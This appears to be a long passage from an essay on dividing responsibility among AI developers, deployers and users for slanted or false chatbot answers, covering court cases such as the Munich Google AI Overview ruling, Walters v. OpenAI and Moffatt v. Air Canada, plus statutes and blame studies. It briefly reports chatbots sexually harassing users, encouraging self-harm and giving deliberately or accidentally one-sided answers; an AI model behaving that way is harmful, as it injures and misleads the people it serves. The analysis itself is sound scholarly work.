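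Companies that run chatbots have less control than a novelist over any particular sentence, but they can monitor conversations as they happen and change the product at any time. When the company behind the companion chatbot Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it reduced their capacity for erotic role play. Similarly, Riot Games analysed players' behaviour in the online game *League of Legends* to detect abuse and intervene automatically. Novelists have almost no control after publication. People reported a rise in suicides among young men after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, but he could not alter the copies already sold or watch how people read them.

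So a company that can foresee this kind of harm and reduce the risk is responsible even if it could not predict the particular answer that caused the harm. Voinea and colleagues add that companies design chatbots to seem like caring people, which makes over-reliance and emotional dependence more foreseeable. They think a company should withdraw a chatbot if grave harms keep recurring and its benefits don't justify the remaining risk, but they don't ask companies to prevent every harm.

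Voinea and colleagues discuss companies that leave out or frame content to suit local politics, customs or markets, though slanted answers are not their main subject. In a country where the rights of sexual minorities are contested, for example, a company might design its chatbot to play down discrimination or treat it as normal. A gay teenager with an unsupportive family might then see few other ways of understanding his situation. Voinea and colleagues hold companies responsible for such harms even when the companies intend none and are only following prevailing norms.

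The argument has to be adapted to fit the rent-control answer. Monitoring can reveal that a user has mentioned suicide, but the employee's conversation would have looked like a success. Developers have to find this kind of slant by testing, for instance by asking the same model about an issue in hundreds of ways. It may be reasonable to withdraw a chatbot that repeatedly encourages self-harm, but it would be unreasonable to withdraw a useful assistant over a mild lean on housing policy. The developer could instead correct the lean or tell deployers about it.

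Developers also differ in how much control they keep after release. Some publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Such a developer, much like Goethe, can release a better version but can't change the copies that others already have. It still owes care before release, perhaps more than other developers do, because it can't correct mistakes in those copies later.

### A duty against careless speech

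In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a more specific duty for developers. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about obvious inventions than about subtle errors and oversimplifications, which can convince even experts. They argue that many such answers could gradually make public knowledge poorer and more uniform, even though a single one may do little damage.

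Wachter and colleagues call language models "incidental truth tellers", which are often right only because true statements are common in the training text and people tend to reward them. The duty they propose for chatbots draws on responsibilities in science, education, archives and libraries, which people already expect to be truthful. Scientists and teachers, for example, have a responsibility to explain uncertainty, criticism and the limits of what they know. The reasoning is attractive because a company that offers a substitute for some of a librarian's work can hardly claim to have none of a librarian's duties.

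The duty would require developers to minimise careless speech, bring their models closer to the truth, and aim for plural and representative sources. The University of Oxford (2024) lists some practical steps: being open about training data and models' limitations, explaining how models are fine-tuned, and building fact-checking and confidence scores into the answers.

The requirement for plural and representative sources applies to the employee's case. If the developer had drawn on tenants' organisations as well as landlords' associations and economists, the answer she received might have had more than one sentence on security for tenants. Fact-checking and confidence scores would not have helped her, since every sentence in the answer was true. A duty to give balanced answers would therefore matter more in cases of slant than a duty to give true ones.

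### Who decides what is balanced

One problem with a duty of balance is that people disagree about what balance is. The developer could defend the rent-control answer by saying it gives each argument space in proportion to its support among economists. A tenants' association could reply that the council asked about residents' lives, not economists' opinions. Neither is obviously mistaken, and it is hard to blame a company for violating a norm that reasonable people reject.

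That defence has a limit, because a developer that uses a contested standard can still disclose it. The assistant could have said at the start of its answer that it weighted arguments by their support among economists. The employee would then have known what was likely to be missing. A developer that has chosen no standard and never measured which way its model leans can't use this defence at all.

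Giving companies a duty to tell the truth could also increase their power over opinion. A company would have to decide which claims are true and which sources are representative, and those decisions would affect everyone who uses its model. Wachter and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they write that eliminating all false and half-true answers before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, and that building one would mean adopting a rigid idea of truth. They therefore want open, democratic processes to guide the work, and Wachter calls for "public governance of truth".

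Public control has its own dangers. Governments also have opinions about issues such as rent control, and a government that could define truth for chatbots could use that power against its critics. The example of the gay teenager shows that a company can cause harm by following local political norms. Democratic procedures reduce the risk, but a majority can still be unfair to the people it outvotes.

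Much of the danger comes from asking anyone to certify the correct answer to a contested question. Developers could instead accept a narrower duty to test their models on contested topics, publish the results and the standard they used, and correct any slant they can't justify. Outsiders could then criticise that standard. For example, tenants' organisations could object to how a developer judges answers about rent control, although the answers might still be unbalanced.

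### What companies ask of users and promise for their models

Companies have often told users to check answers themselves. Wachter and colleagues collected product descriptions and notices in use by 2024. Microsoft compared its Bing chatbot to a research assistant, but told users to "double check the facts" before acting on its answers. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might give inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Google told people to double-check Gemini's answers and offered a button that searched the web for supporting pages. It warned that the button could also make mistakes, so users should still read the pages.

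Such warnings are fair, because users should know that an assistant makes mistakes, but a warning that covers every answer does not help people decide which ones to check. Wachter and colleagues also complain that the notices were easy to miss. Of the notices they collected for ChatGPT, Gemini and Bing, only Bing's mentioned that a convincing answer might be incomplete, and checking the facts, as it advised, would not have revealed what was missing.

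Companies' published principles for their models are more ambitious. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes "doing work people can rely on".

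A company doesn't contradict itself by aiming for reliable work and admitting that it sometimes fails. But if it encourages people to rely on its assistant, it can't treat their reliance as misuse. Respecting human agency also seems to require more than accuracy. An answer that gives a city employee only one side of a policy debate does little to help her understand the choice, even if every sentence is true.

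The Model Spec also sets out who may direct the model. OpenAI sets the limits and trains its models to respect them. Businesses that build on the models direct their own applications within those limits. OpenAI calls these businesses developers, and in the rent-control case they are the deployers. Users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the deployer. Because deployers have this authority, they should also be responsible for how they use it. A deployer that tells the assistant to stress the drawbacks of regulation is responsible for that instruction, while OpenAI is responsible for deciding whether to allow such instructions.

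Anthropic also lets business customers configure Claude to reflect their own values. A political party or a religious charity may legitimately want an assistant that argues for its views, and its users usually know whose assistant they are using. But an employee who opens an assistant on a city's intranet expects neutral help. A developer that lets deployers add a slant could require them to tell users about it.

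Published principles are most useful when they settle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and criticised many of its new examples because their answers were too obvious to teach the model or the reader much. A harder case would be a deployer instructing an assistant to emphasise investment when a city employee asks a neutral question. An assistant that complies respects the deployer's authority but makes the issue harder for the user to understand.

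OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives another reason for publishing such principles. The company wrote that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and opposed leaving control to a few people. A public document helps people understand and criticise the company's choices, but OpenAI still writes the Model Spec, so for now outsiders can only try to persuade it.

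### What deployers know and what they can't see

The deployer knows more about the setting than the developer and more about the system than the user. It wrote the instructions and knew that city staff would use the assistant to prepare briefings. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports on a discussion in Singapore, funded by Google's charitable arm, among people from industry, government and academia. The report concludes that deployers are well placed to test models for their own sector, manage the risks there and teach users about their responsibilities.

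Deployers reply that they can't inspect how a model was trained. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which each party lacks some knowledge or technical skill. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt the models for particular uses, but are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users know best what they want the answer for, but may not know about weaknesses others have already found. Recipients, such as the council and the residents, are at the end of the chain and had no part in producing the answer.

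Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, give three reasons why users may not learn about a risk, and any of them could apply to the rent-control case. The developer may know that its model leans against rent control but keep its test results confidential. It may never have tested the model on housing policy. Or the slant may come from a combination of choices by the developer and the deployer that each look harmless on their own. For example, if the model tends to discuss drawbacks first and the deployer tells it to keep answers to five paragraphs, the tenants' arguments could shrink to a sentence when they might otherwise have filled three more paragraphs.

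Participants in Singapore used a manufacturing analogy to discuss how much deployers can blame on developers. If a model is like a raw material, with standard properties that any buyer can find out, the company that makes it into a product is responsible for most of what goes wrong. If it is more like a component that its maker designed and only its maker fully understands, the maker is responsible for more. Language models are more like components, because developers choose the training text and the traits to reward, and deployers can't discover all the effects of those choices. Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to study but doesn't by itself reveal its training data.

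On most views, an AI model can't bear responsibility for its answers as a person can, so its developer can't pass responsibility to it. This makes the comparison some participants drew between developers and universities less convincing. Universities are not responsible for what their graduates do, but a graduate who gives bad advice can explain it, apologise and lose her job.

Deployers also have less of an excuse than they suggest, because they can test a model's answers without knowing how it was trained. The deployer could have asked its assistant 50 questions about contested city policies and counted how much space each side received. If it found a lean, it could have changed its instructions, tried another model or warned the city. None of these remedies is certain to work, particularly since many models lean the same way, but a deployer that didn't run a test like this can't fairly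 claim that it couldn't have known.

Small deployers have little bargaining power. Norhashim reports that banks negotiate specific terms with developers because regulators hold the banks directly liable for failures and biases in their AI systems. Other deployers may have to accept a developer's standard contract or go without the product. Some developers have promised to cover their customers' losses from copyright claims, which shows that developers can accept responsibility for risks their customers face. A similar promise about slanted answers would be harder to write because the parties would first have to agree on how to measure slant.

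The city also has duties, because it chose to put the assistant on its intranet and let staff use it for briefings. Reed and colleagues argue that when an AI system only analyses and presents information, the organisation using it remains responsible for what it does, and must use training and internal procedures to stop staff from simply approving whatever the system suggests. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this, because an organisation that chooses to use such a system takes on responsibility for its output. The city's case is much milder, but the city could not excuse the briefing's slant just because nobody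 there had chosen it.

### Three ways to divide the duties

The simplest proposal is to make the user the final check. The companies supply a tool, warn that it makes mistakes, and leave the rest to the person who decides what to do with the answer. This makes it clear who has to act. It also suits cases where only the user knows what the answer is for, since the developer could not have known that a question about rent control would lead to a council briefing.

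Voinea et al. and Wachter et al. both put the main duty on the companies that build and profit from chatbots, because these companies can correct a fault for everyone. This approach protects users who can't check answers for themselves, and it doesn't depend on millions of people each noticing the same slant.

Reed and colleagues propose that each party's responsibility should depend on its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They don't want this to reduce the responsibility of the organisation that uses the AI, and in regulated activities they would still hold that organisation primarily responsible. Germani and Spitale similarly argue that parties have different responsibilities because they influence the answer in different ways, and that sharing responsibility does not dilute it.

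The table applies the three proposals to possible sources of the rent-control slant. It names the party that would bear most of the responsibility.

| Source of the slant | User as final check | Company first | Control and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Employee | Developer | Developer |
| System prompt | Employee | Deployer | Deployer |
| One-sided files that the city supplied | Employee | Deployer | City |
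| Employee's earlier messages about landlords | Employee | Developer | Employee |

Making the user the final check gives the same result in every row. A deployer that deliberately told the assistant to favour landlords would bear no responsibility as long as it had warned users to check the answers. The companies would also have little reason to look for bias, although they can find and remove it far more easily than users can.

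The company-first approach rightly makes the deployer responsible for its prompt, but it gives the city and the employee too little responsibility. If the employee had spent an hour using the assistant to answer landlords' complaints, she would have had good reason to start a fresh conversation before writing a neutral briefing. The developer might share responsibility if its model adapts too readily to earlier messages, but it could not have known that her task had changed.

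Dividing responsibility by control and knowledge gives the most convincing results, and it also allows for smaller shares. In the first row, the developer would be mainly responsible for the slant, the deployer for not testing the assistant on city policies, and the employee for not asking about tenants. But this only works if someone can find out where the slant came from, which the council and the employee can't do on their own. The party that holds the evidence should therefore have to produce it. If the deployer refused to share its system prompt, the council could reasonably assume that the prompt had contributed to the slant.

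This approach can still leave responsibility for some of the harm unassigned. In the example of the five-paragraph limit, each company made a reasonable choice, and Reed and colleagues accept that in such cases no party may be fully responsible morally. The companies would still have a duty to investigate and fix the result once someone pointed it out. Selling the assistant unchanged after that would be a fault, even if the original design was not.

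Much of this would be easier if each party passed on what it knew. The developer could give deployers its test results on contested policies and show the city its instructions. The city could tell staff which documents the assistant searches, and the employee could tell the council how she had used it. Reed and colleagues warn that contracts alone may not achieve this, because companies want to keep information confidential and customers don't know what to ask for. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on what users should obtain from their suppliers. Guidance for a city could start with the system prompt, the list of documents, and the results of any tests for political bias.

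## How courts and statutes divide liability

When someone sues over a chatbot's false answer, much depends on whether the company can defend itself by showing that it told users to check the chatbot's answers. A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of this defence in 2024. A judge in the US state of Georgia gave such warnings considerable weight in 2025, and a court in Munich gave them almost none in 2026. All three disputes were about false statements, but in the Georgia and Munich cases the people and companies described in the answers sued, rather than users who had relied on them.

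### Google's summaries in Munich

Google often displays an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. On 20 January 2026, a search for the German word for "scam" and Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, produced an overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions, ignored their letters and kept changing its name. Another overview six days later added that the shop billed for phone calls that many customers could not remember. Google's autocomplete itself suggested the word "scam" to people who typed the shop's name.

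The overviews had mixed the publisher up with other companies. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about those companies, which did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. In its *Final Judgment* (2026), Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

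The official German text of the ruling, from the Munich regional court (Landgericht, or LG), is dated 28 May (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, gives the same date and describes the ruling as an interim injunction, which a court grants on provisional evidence. Press reports gave the wrong date, such as 12 June in Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). In June, the ruling was not yet final and Google said it would appeal. Google called the case one of "specific and narrow errors" in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content* (2026).

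Google's main defence was that it had only displayed other people's information. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had decided that a search engine must act against a page in its results only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges in Munich declined to apply this rule to the overviews, for three reasons:

1. The overviews used their own words and structure. They answered the question with "Yes", listed typical features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do.
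2. They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publisher and the other companies.
3. The publisher could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, who had never made those claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for the rest.

The third reason resembles the philosophers' worry about responsibility gaps. The court avoided such a gap by assigning responsibility to the party that had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms. It also thought the 2018 rule rested on two facts that did not hold here: people need search engines to use the internet sensibly, and a search engine can't easily investigate what strangers have written on their websites. People can manage without overviews, and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it.

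### Why "users can check" failed

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich Regional Court I accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker generally remains liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. Many people read only the front page, so a publisher can't defend a false headline that makes sense on its own by pointing to a correct article inside. The court found that an overview also makes sense on its own and gives readers no reason to check it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

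The experiment by Yazan and colleagues supports the court's view of ordinary readers, because many participants never opened a regular website to check the chatbot's answers.

The judgment does not settle how a prominent warning would affect liability, because nothing in the overviews' text indicated that it might be unreliable. The remark about usefulness makes it doubtful that a general warning under every answer would have been enough. A more specific warning, such as a note that the sources might concern a different company, would have given readers a concrete reason to check.

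The ruling is also narrower than some commentary suggests. The publishers sought an injunction, which requires no fault under German law, rather than damages. Because they had complained twice, the court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the duty after a complaint may matter more in practice than whose statement the overview was, because the court did not limit that duty to obvious violations.

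Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin reached a different view of AI search summaries. According to Grünecker, it found that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and that the search engine only supplies the technical framework. Grünecker prefers this approach, partly because companies that are liable for every generated sentence may block too much. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the two rulings are compatible if the Munich ruling depends on the facts of its case. Treating a summary as other people's information is plausible when it is faithful, but much less so when it makes claims that none of its sources contain.

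Neither case involved a user who had tried to produce the harmful text. A German court considered that possibility in a copyright judgment. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, a language model's operators are liable for infringing outputs because they control those outputs. A user can take over that control by provoking the output, but a simple prompt is not enough. If other courts extended this idea beyond copyright, the housing employee would not be treated as controlling the answer because she asked a plain question about rent control.

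### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely reported that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The ABA Journal reports that Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him on 19 May 2025.

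The first ground was that the answer had not defamed Walters. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably take it as describing "actual facts" about the person. Cason asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT produces made-up information, and he had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers. AEI, an American think tank, notes that he had also received replies from ChatGPT that it could not open the link he had sent and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. Within an hour and a half, he knew that the accusation was false.

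The claim would also have failed on two other grounds, even if Riehl had believed the answer. Walters offered no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable publisher. He argued that releasing a model known to make errors was negligent in itself, but Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

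The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks such a weak case offers only limited lessons. He points out that if disclaimers alone were enough to avoid liability, nobody could win a suit of this kind. He also questions whether OpenAI should be judged by industry standards, because a company of its size more or less sets them.

Warnings therefore mattered more in Georgia partly because of who read the answer. Riehl was a board member of the foundation, received warnings about this particular request, and did not believe what he read. The Munich judges asked how an average user would understand a text that anyone might see. A Georgia court could still find defamation if ChatGPT gave a stranger the same answer about Walters without the specific warnings and the stranger believed it, although Walters would also have to prove fault and damage.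 The housing employee is more like the stranger than like Riehl, because she had no particular reason to doubt the answer and relied on it.

### Air Canada and the deployer

The Canadian dispute was between Air Canada and Jake Moffatt, a customer who had relied on the airline's chatbot. Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

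Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, quote Air Canada's defence that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The tribunal also saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

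Air Canada had to pay the customer regardless of who had built the chatbot, and could then try to recover the money from its supplier. Holding the deployer liable suits a question about fares especially well, because Air Canada sets its own fares. A company whose assistant answers questions about housing policy has no such authority over the subject, so it is harder to argue that the company promised users a correct answer. The decision also carries less weight than Schneier and Sanders suggest in calling it a potential precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts.

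Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat AI agents like employees. A company is liable for the mistakes of people it hires to write summaries, and Schneier and Sanders see no reason why it should escape liability by using software instead. They accept that this could make some products unprofitable. Tests found errors in about 10% of Google's overviews, they write, which at 5 trillion searches a year would come to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, so the true number must be lower, and most errors harm nobody.

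In the United States, a company might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet services from liability for information that someone else provides. This protection fits a list of links better than text that the company's own model generates. The Munich judges made a similar distinction when they refused Google the protection that European law gives companies that merely host other people's content.

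### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Once several parties are liable, a court has to decide how far the claimant's own carelessness reduces the award, and which defendant pays what. Suppose a small building firm loses $100,000 because it followed an assistant's wrong answer about permits. The court finds the firm 20% at fault for not checking, the developer 50% and the deployer 30%. The result depends on which rules apply:

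| Rule | What it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault | How much the firm recovers | $80,000 |
| Contributory negligence | How much the firm recovers | Nothing |
| Several liability | Who pays the $80,000 | Developer $50,000, deployer $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Who pays the $80,000 | The firm can collect all of it from either company |

Contributory negligence is the older and harsher rule, under which any fault on the claimant's side defeats the claim. A few American states, including Maryland and Virginia, still use it. Most of the others use a version of comparative fault that bars claimants whose share of the fault is about half or more. If the firm were 60% at fault, it would recover $40,000 under pure comparative fault and nothing in states with this bar.

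The choice between several and joint liability matters most when one defendant can't pay. If the developer is bankrupt, the firm collects only the deployer's $30,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, it collects the full $80,000 from the deployer, which would normally be entitled to recover $50,000 from the developer but probably won't. Joint liability therefore protects claimants at the expense of whichever company is easiest to find and still has money. For an AI assistant, that may well be a local deployer rather than a developer abroad.

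Under comparative fault, a court can also give a warning some weight without treating it as decisive. If the assistant had warned the firm that its permit rules might be out of date and the firm had ignored the warning, the court might raise the firm's share of fault to 40%, reducing the award to $60,000. If the developer and deployer split that amount in the same proportion as before, the developer would owe $37,500 and the deployer $22,500.

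A user's over-reliance reduces a claim only when the user is the one suing. The publisher in Munich had not been careless, so other people's failure to follow the links could not reduce its claim. If an over-reliant user passes on a wrong answer and someone else suffers the loss, the user may be sued. With the same percentages, the injured person could recover the whole $100,000, of which the user would owe $20,000 under several liability. If the user is an employee acting as part of her job, her employer usually has to pay.

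The percentages are rough estimates that a judge or jury makes from the evidence. No formula determines whether a developer should bear 50% or 35% of the responsibility for an untested model. A claimant who can't obtain the system prompt or the test results may be unable to show that the developer or deployer was at fault at all.

### Statutes on developers and deployers

Legislators have started to add rules for AI to this older law. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute would bar Air Canada's defence there. Defendants may still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and may point to the fault of others. A developer can therefore still make a version of Matthias's argument that nobody could have predicted the answer.

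Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers. It replaces a broader act from 2024 and is due to take effect in January 2027. The law applies to automated systems that influence important decisions about individuals, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a flat. In a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people adopted an AI's preference for applicants of one race. If an employer were sued for discrimination in a similar case, it could argue under the law that the developer was partly at fault, and the developer could reply that the employer had misused the system. A law of this kind would not cover a briefing on rent control, because the briefing does not decide anything about a particular person.

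The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even when they are not at fault. Companies liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally, and the injured person's own fault can reduce the award. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

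However, the directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, and it excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. The building firm in the example would get nothing because it is not a natural person and its loss is purely financial.

Even when someone is injured, it is unclear whether bad advice counts as a defective product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the earlier directive covered physical products and not the information in them. The new directive includes software but still excludes information as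 such. A chatbot's maker will probably argue that its answer is information, like the column, while an injured user will probably argue that the software that produced the answer was defective.

The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance on high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring. An assistant that helps officials draft briefings is not normally high-risk.

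Awareness is also a modest goal, because warnings did not protect people from biased writing suggestions in experiments by Williams-Ceci and her colleagues. Requiring overseers to have training and authority may help more, since they need both to reject an answer. The Act does not itself compensate anyone. The judges in Munich set it aside because it offers someone in the publisher's position only a complaint to a supervisory authority.

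### When every statement is true

None of this helps much against the rent-control answer, because defamation law protects reputations and the answer described no identifiable person or company. Even if it had named a tenants' association, the association would have needed to show that the statement was false. LG München I confirms that German law generally requires people to put up with true statements of fact that damage them. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a wrong AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

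The Munich publishers lost on a point even closer to slant. They asked the court to forbid the claim that they sold subscriptions in a disreputable way, but the court found that claim in neither overview. Readers might draw that conclusion, the judges wrote, but a court can't forbid an opinion that readers form for themselves. It can forbid an unstated claim only if the claim is factual and readers are bound to infer it. Otherwise, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible inference. A reader of the rent-control answer may well infer that rent control does more harm than good, but that is an opinion, and readers are not bound to infer it.

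The law sometimes punishes people who mislead others by selecting which true statements to make. A seller who truthfully praises a house's new roof but hides that it leaks may be liable for deceit. Consumer law in many countries also forbids companies from leaving out facts that buyers need. These rules could cover an assistant that recommended its owner's products without mentioning their known faults. Professional advisers may also owe their clients a balanced account of the risks. Each of these cases involves a transaction or a client, and usually some agreement on which facts mattered.

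Tenants who wanted compensation for the briefing would also have to show that the developer, the deployer or the city owed them a duty to present the issue fairly, that the council would have voted differently after a balanced briefing, and that the difference cost them a measurable sum. A court would hesitate to reconstruct the councillors' votes, because councillors weigh many other considerations. The law offers no damages for the most certain harm, which was that the debate spent its time on side effects.

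There are good reasons to leave most slanted answers alone. A general ban would require judges to decide how much space each side of a political dispute deserves, and it would be hard to apply to chatbots without inviting calls to apply it to newspapers too. The Munich ruling suggests one possible difference between them, since the court gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm produced the overview and it did not express anyone's conviction. But the overview's opinion rested on false facts, and the court did not consider an opinion based on true facts.

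### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

Customers can demand balance that the law does not otherwise require, and the US federal government has done so. The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on putting the principles into contracts. If an agency ends a contract because a supplier violated the principles, the supplier may have to pay for removing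 the system.

Unlike most law that applies to slanted answers, the order does not require anyone to prove a false statement or a financial loss. It also gives suppliers a reason to disclose how their models work, since they can show compliance by revealing system prompts, specifications or test results. In the rent-control case, similar terms might have revealed an instruction to stress the drawbacks of regulation.

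Critics object that the order itself is not neutral. Its title attacks one political side, and its main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which mostly the left supports. A cautious supplier may therefore worry more about answers that sound progressive than about equally slanted conservative ones. Supporters can reply that several studies found models leaning left, so a neutral rule would mostly correct left-leaning answers. That would justify applying the same test to both kinds of lean, but it would not justify naming only one of them in the order.

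The standard is also vague. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests of political bias, and a model could pass one and do badly on the other. An official who disliked a model's answers could easily call them ideological. That discretion raises a concern about free speech. Like any customer, a government may choose what it buys, but suppliers usually sell much the same model to everyone. If they change it to keep a federal contract, the government's preferences will also affect what private users read. A separate version for federal agencies would reduce this problem but cost more.

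The rule against building in partisan judgments covers only intentional ones, so it doesn't cover unintended slant from training text or an agency's own files. The truth-seeking principle might cover some answers with this slant, but it is a poor fit for those whose statements are all true.

The order does not bind cities either, although a city can write its own contract terms. It could require the deployer to disclose the system prompt and test the assistant for slant against a standard the council had approved in public. If the answers failed the test, the city could demand a correction or end the contract without proving that anyone lost money.

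## Whom people blame

Tenants who can't sue over the briefing can still decide whom to blame for it, and some of them might serve on a jury in another dispute. Psychologists study such judgments by giving people a short written case in which an AI system contributes to harm, then asking how much they blame the user, the company, the programmer or the AI. Researchers usually write several versions of the case, assign them at random and compare the answers.

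### Dividing blame and rating it

Some researchers ask participants to divide 100 points of blame among the parties, and others ask for a separate rating of each party. The same opinion can look different in the two formats. Suppose a resident rates the housing employee, the deployer and the developer at 60 out of 100 each and doesn't blame the assistant at all. If she had 100 points to divide, each of the three would get about 33. If she then decided that the assistant deserved a 60 too, her ratings of the others would stay the same, but their shares would drop to 25 each.

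Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied how seeing a mind in an AI affects whom people blame. In the first of three studies, 180 people divided responsibility for cases based on real incidents, including a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas and a system that hid important news. On average, they gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. Participants who thought the AI could plan or feel gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

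The other two studies varied how human the AI seemed. In one, some participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. In the other, some read about an AI called Tony, who played the guitar. The remaining participants in both studies read about ordinary software.

| Format | Party | AI with a personality | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
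| Separate ratings (1 to 7) | AI | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| | Company | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Shares of 100% | AI | 10% | 6% |
| | Company | 23% | 29% |

Giving the AI a personality increased the blame it received, whether participants divided a fixed total of blame or rated each party separately. The company received less blame only when participants divided a fixed total. Its separate rating rose slightly, but not significantly. The two studies used different cases, and the results for shares only just reached significance in one-sided tests. The safest interpretation is that people are more willing to start blaming an AI than to stop blaming a company.

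 Joo also advises caution, because the result depends so much on the format.

Courts that apportion fault need percentages, so dividing 100 points among the parties is closer to a jury's task than rating each party separately. Separate ratings are better for finding out whether people excuse anyone.

### A mock jury and an AI that cannot pay

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what jurors might do with blame that the law won't let them put on an AI. Their 199 American participants first learned to count only careless conduct that helped to cause a foreseeable harm. Each then judged two of four cases in which someone had lost $100,000. The parties were the victim, a user, an AI system and the company that had both developed and deployed it. There were three rounds:

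1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the amounts.

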